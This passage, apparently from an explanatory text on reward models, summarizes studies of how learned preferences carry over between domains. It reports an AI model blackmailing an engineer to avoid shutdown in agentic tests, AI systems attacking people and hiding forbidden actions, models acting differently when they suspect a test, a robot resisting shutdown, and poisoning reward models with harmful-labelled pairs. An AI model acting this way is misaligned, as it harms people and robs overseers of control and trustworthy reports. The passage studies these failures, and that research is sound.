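Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each domain and then merge them. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that judge answers about mathematics, code and safety. Each model reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one.

They first show why training a single model on all domains at once is unsatisfactory. The table shows the model's accuracy on RewardBench as they added domains to the training data.

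| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All three | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Adding code and then safety reduced accuracy on mathematics by almost four points. Su and colleagues attribute such losses to interference, in which a change that improves the network in one domain makes it worse in another.

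In their method, the specialists train separately and then teach a single student model. The student writes a critique, and the specialist for that domain assesses it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the specialist assigns a token a higher probability than the student did, the student becomes more likely to produce it. Otherwise, the student becomes less likely to produce it. Mathematical critiques are long and made up 63% of the tokens, so the researchers adjusted the influence of each domain. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety.

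The merged model was about as good as the specialists. Across 12 sets of test questions, it averaged 79.5%, compared with 79.1% when each specialist judged its own domain. On most tests, it also beat the model trained on everything at once.

These results show that one network can hold three kinds of expertise, but not how to combine three kinds of value. Training sends each comparison to a single specialist, so the student never learns how much mathematical accuracy is worth in terms of safety. The adjustment for long critiques doesn't supply this trade-off either, because it sets each domain's share of the training, not its scaling constant. The safety specialist does balance harmful answers against excessive refusals, but both concerns fall within its own domain. The interference that Su and colleagues found comes from training a shared network, and it would occur even if people's values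 in the three domains were perfectly separable.

### Combinations missing from the data

Even a model that has the relevant context may not have seen enough combinations to learn how that context matters. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, using a robot that should shut down if and only if a person tells it to. They assume that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the robot's task, so the overall utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The shutdown term must depend on the person's instruction, because she wants the robot to stop only if she has told it to.

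If the data leave out the instruction, the robot learns whichever preference is more common, and will always tend to resist shutdown or always tend to cause it. Including the instruction may not be enough. Suppose the data cover these cases:

| Task | Person says "stop" | Person says "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | prefers stopping | prefers continuing |
| Cooking | no data | prefers continuing |

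If the instruction to stop matters equally for every task, the robot should also stop cooking when the person says so. But a utility function in which finishing a meal outweighs the instruction fits the data just as well. More examples of the three cases already covered would not show which is right.

The city's surveys would have the same gap if the transport department asked about injuries only with wetland fixed at 300 hectares, and the parks department asked about wetland only with injuries fixed at 60. Neither survey would then cover the combination of 48 injuries and 340 hectares.

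Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the shutdown preference into the robot instead of learning it. A fixed bonus for obeying would have to be larger than any possible gain from the task, but the gains add up as the robot takes on more tasks, so no finite bonus is large enough for every case. They therefore give the instruction strict priority, and the robot considers its task only when comparing options that obey equally well. The resident who would not accept one more injury for any amount of wetland has the same kind of preference, which violates the continuity assumption in Debreu's theorem.

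Strict priority suits a shutdown instruction because the instruction is clear and the robot can easily tell whether it has obeyed. It is harder to apply to a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries a small risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave this rule strict priority might refuse to drive.

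## Do preferences a model learns in one domain carry over to others?

Developers often use a reward model's scores in domains where nobody has collected people's comparisons of answers. To find out whether its preferences carry over, researchers train it on comparisons from one domain, the *source*, and test it on another, the *target*, with no further training. Its accuracy is the share of target pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, and random guessing would be right half the time.

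Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on the target domain with its accuracy on new examples from the source domain. But some test sets are harder than others, so a fall from 80% to 70% may not be a failure to transfer if no model can score above 70% on the target. Training another copy of the model on the target domain shows how much better the original could have done.

Suppose the city trains a reward model on residents' choices between road proposals. It picks the preferred road proposal 80% of the time but the preferred park proposal only 60% of the time, while a copy trained on park proposals reaches 80% on parks. The model may have learned to favour long documents, because residents tended to prefer road proposals with more detailed plans. Or it may have learned, correctly, that residents would pay $100,000 to finish a road a year earlier, but only $20,000 to finish a park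 a year earlier. In that case the model learned what residents prefer for roads, but they make different trade-offs for parks.

More varied road data might stop the model favouring long documents, but only data about parks could reveal the $20,000. The city could find out which problem it has by showing residents pairs of park proposals that are equally long and differ only in cost and finishing date. If the residents' choices again imply $100,000 a year and the model's scores don't, the error is in the model.

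### Three datasets about helpfulness

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the comparisons and a larger one learns from its labels. This imitates a future where people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. They also trained large models on the original labels, which shows how well preferences carry over when the supervision is good. The table gives the accuracy of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the helpfulness data.

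| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3, but only about 12 of those points came from training on a different dataset. The rest came from Anthropic Helpful being a harder test, on which even a model trained for it scored only 72.6%. Averaged over all dataset pairs and two model families, the loss from training on a different dataset was 5.2 points. It was much larger for helpfulness (8.4) than for harmlessness (2.0). In one case, a model trained on a different harmlessness dataset beat the model trained on the target dataset, 96.5% to 89.3%.

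Under the standard method, replacing the original labels with a small model's labels lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. Le and colleagues reduced this drop to 0.2 points by penalizing the large model whenever its internal representation of an answer moved far from its position before training. The other 5.2 points of the decline come from the change of dataset, so better supervision in the source domain would not remove them.

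We can't tell from the study which of the two explanations applies, because the datasets differ in too many ways at once. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so a model trained on the long answers may be bad at judging short ones. The judges may also have applied different standards, since people chose between two answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded the answers for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 scored them for UltraFeedback.

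All the transfers were also between datasets with the same broad aim. By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues' model trained only on harmlessness preferences picked the more helpful answer no better than chance.

### Gaps that mislead

*Preference tuning* uses comparisons to train the model that writes the answers, so the test of transfer is whether its answers also improve in a new domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested three shifts: from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, from questions on an engineering forum to questions on a cooking forum, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

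The table shows some of the results for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In each case, the researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers from the source domain, then tuned it on preferences from that domain. KTO, DPO and ORPO are methods of preference tuning that need no separate reward model. For summaries and forum answers, the score is the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's output to a human-written one. For safety, it is the percentage of answers that an automatic moderation tool did not flag.

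| Move | Model and method | Source, before → after | Target, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit to news | Llama, KTO | 45.0 → 81.1 | 16.0 → 51.1 |
| Engineering to cooking | Llama, DPO | 54.6 → 64.0 | 61.4 → 62.0 |
| Cybercrime to violence | OLMo, KTO | 35.9 → 65.7 | 48.2 → 61.6 |
| Cybercrime to violence | OLMo, ORPO | 35.9 → 47.7 | 48.2 → 41.9 |

Comparing scores before and after training suggests that preferences transfer well for summaries and badly for forum answers. Training raised the scores on both Reddit and news summaries by about 35 points. On the forums, it raised the engineering score by 9 points and left the cooking score almost unchanged. The final scores alone would suggest the opposite, because the gap between source and target is 30 points for summaries and 2 for forum answers, but the gap between Reddit and news was already 29 points before training.

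Part of the gain in Llama's summaries came from imitation, which alone brought its scores to 59.6 on Reddit and 36.1 on news. Preference tuning then added 21.5 points on Reddit and 15.0 on news, so about 70% of its benefit on Reddit carried over to news. After training with ORPO, OLMo gave more safe answers about cybercrime but fewer about violence.

Success on the source domain also doesn't show which method will do best on the target. Llama scored 81.1 on Reddit when trained with KTO and only 62.6 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but on news it scored higher with GRPO (58.8) than with KTO (51.1).

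The most effective remedy was to have a larger model write answers to prompts from the target domain and to train on those as the preferred answers. Llama then won 83.4% of comparisons on news, even when trained only to imitate the answers. However, this method supplies new preferences for the target domain, from the larger model rather than from people, instead of carrying over the old ones. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the method made the outputs less varied.

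### From bad medical advice to bad career advice

Preferences can also carry over much further than is desirable. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took reward models that reliably preferred sound advice and trained them on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. They then tested the models on eight kinds of advice. They also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better.

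| Share of pairs in which the model preferred the harmful answer | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs | After politeness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home and DIY safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |
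| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |

Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in any domain. Style is unlikely to explain the change, since one AI system wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, and the researchers matched the answers for length and hedging.

The effect was weaker on questions less similar to the training data. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the share of harmful preferences was 17% after medical training and 37% after financial training. Most of the harmful preferences came from a few questions that resembled requests for advice, including one about a husband and one about making money quickly.

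On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, the two corrupted models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored an unmodified reward model based on Qwen. Someone who downloaded one of them to train a chatbot might not notice the problem from its score.

The training pairs didn't show where the preference for harm should stop, since "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice" fit them equally well. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a language model can learn the narrow rule, but that the general rule fits the training data better for the same size of change to the network. Ordinary training therefore tends towards the general rule. The data in the shutdown example also didn't show where the learned preference should stop.

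A model's rankings may also differ from what it writes. When Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama language model on the same pairs with DPO, it assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in about 70% of the test pairs, up from 25%. Yet none of the 800 answers it wrote to the open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

### Teaching reasons

Developers of AI assistants want some preferences, such as a preference for honesty, to carry over to every domain. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a model acts on its own in a fictional workplace where it could reach its goal by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of such tests.

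| Additional training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on this data matched the best result from the other data with a small fraction as much material, and it also led to the best score on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations. Such training can even do harm, by removing the test failures that warn of a problem without removing much of the problem.

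The quality of the explanations seems to matter a lot. When the researchers made the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. But the rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

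Similarity between domains poorly predicted what would carry over. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own with software tools. But the advice data also consisted of ordinary conversations, and what the model learned from it carried over very well.

What a model prefers in other domains depends on both its alignment examples and what it learned before them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

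These successes come from experiments on fairly small sets of scenarios. Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, since some training can carry over to very different situations even if most doesn't. But developers can't yet tell which training will carry over without testing it in situations unlike the training data.

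Even a well-designed test may misestimate how much a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often think about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking of models carried over better than the level of misbehaviour, as with people's caution about risk.

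### Right answers and wrong exchange rates

Nearly all these tests check whether a model prefers the better of two answers *within* a domain, so they can't show how much it values one domain relative to another. Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on a private operation. One draft reply has better medical information, and another has better financial information. The table shows how much each improvement adds to the score under two reward models.

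| | Better medical information | Better financial information |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 2 |
| Model Y | 3 | 6 |

Model Y gives three times as many points as Model X for anything financial but is otherwise identical. Both models rank answers to purely medical questions the same way, and likewise for purely financial ones, so they have the same accuracy in each domain, which could be 100%. But when one draft has better medical information and the other has better financial information, Model X scores the first higher and Model Y scores the second higher. Training on more medical pairs and more financial pairs would not necessarily correct either model. This is the problem of scaling constants again, and merging specialist reward models doesn't solve it either.

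Puri and Prakash's control model shows that training can change these relative sizes unintentionally. After the politeness training, the model still preferred the sound answer in about 90% of pairs, but the difference in score between sound and harmful answers shrank unevenly, from an average of 37.1 to 3.0.

| Average lead of the sound answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 43.6 | 4.3 |
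| Home and DIY safety | 31.0 | 2.0 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Before the training, the score gap between sound and harmful advice was 1.4 times as large for relationships as for home safety. Afterwards, it was 2.1 times as large. Both measurements used the same pairs of answers, so differences in how harmful the answers were can't explain the change. The training concerned only the politeness of medical answers, yet anyone using the scores to weigh relationship advice against home safety advice would have got a ratio about 50% higher after it. However, a difference in score was never a good measure of how much people care.

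The city could measure its reward model's exchange rate directly by giving the model the same comparison of injuries and hectares that it gives residents. If the model scores one fewer injury the same as ten more hectares of wetland, and residents equate it with four, the model undervalues wetland by their standards, even if it ranks road schemes and wetland schemes accurately when each is considered separately. Repeating the comparison with a different baseline number of injuries would show whether the model's rate changes when the residents' rate does.

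A model's judgment about one rule can also change when it considers other rules at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied AI judges that decide whether an answer breaks a rule. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke a rule about regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the full set of rules, which included that one.

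The inconsistency was almost always toward leniency, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Liao and colleagues suspect the inconsistency arises partly because developers usually grade models on one rule at a time during training. If exchange rates are as sensitive to what else the model is considering, a rate measured with only injuries and wetland may not hold when the city's assistant has to weigh ten attributes at once.
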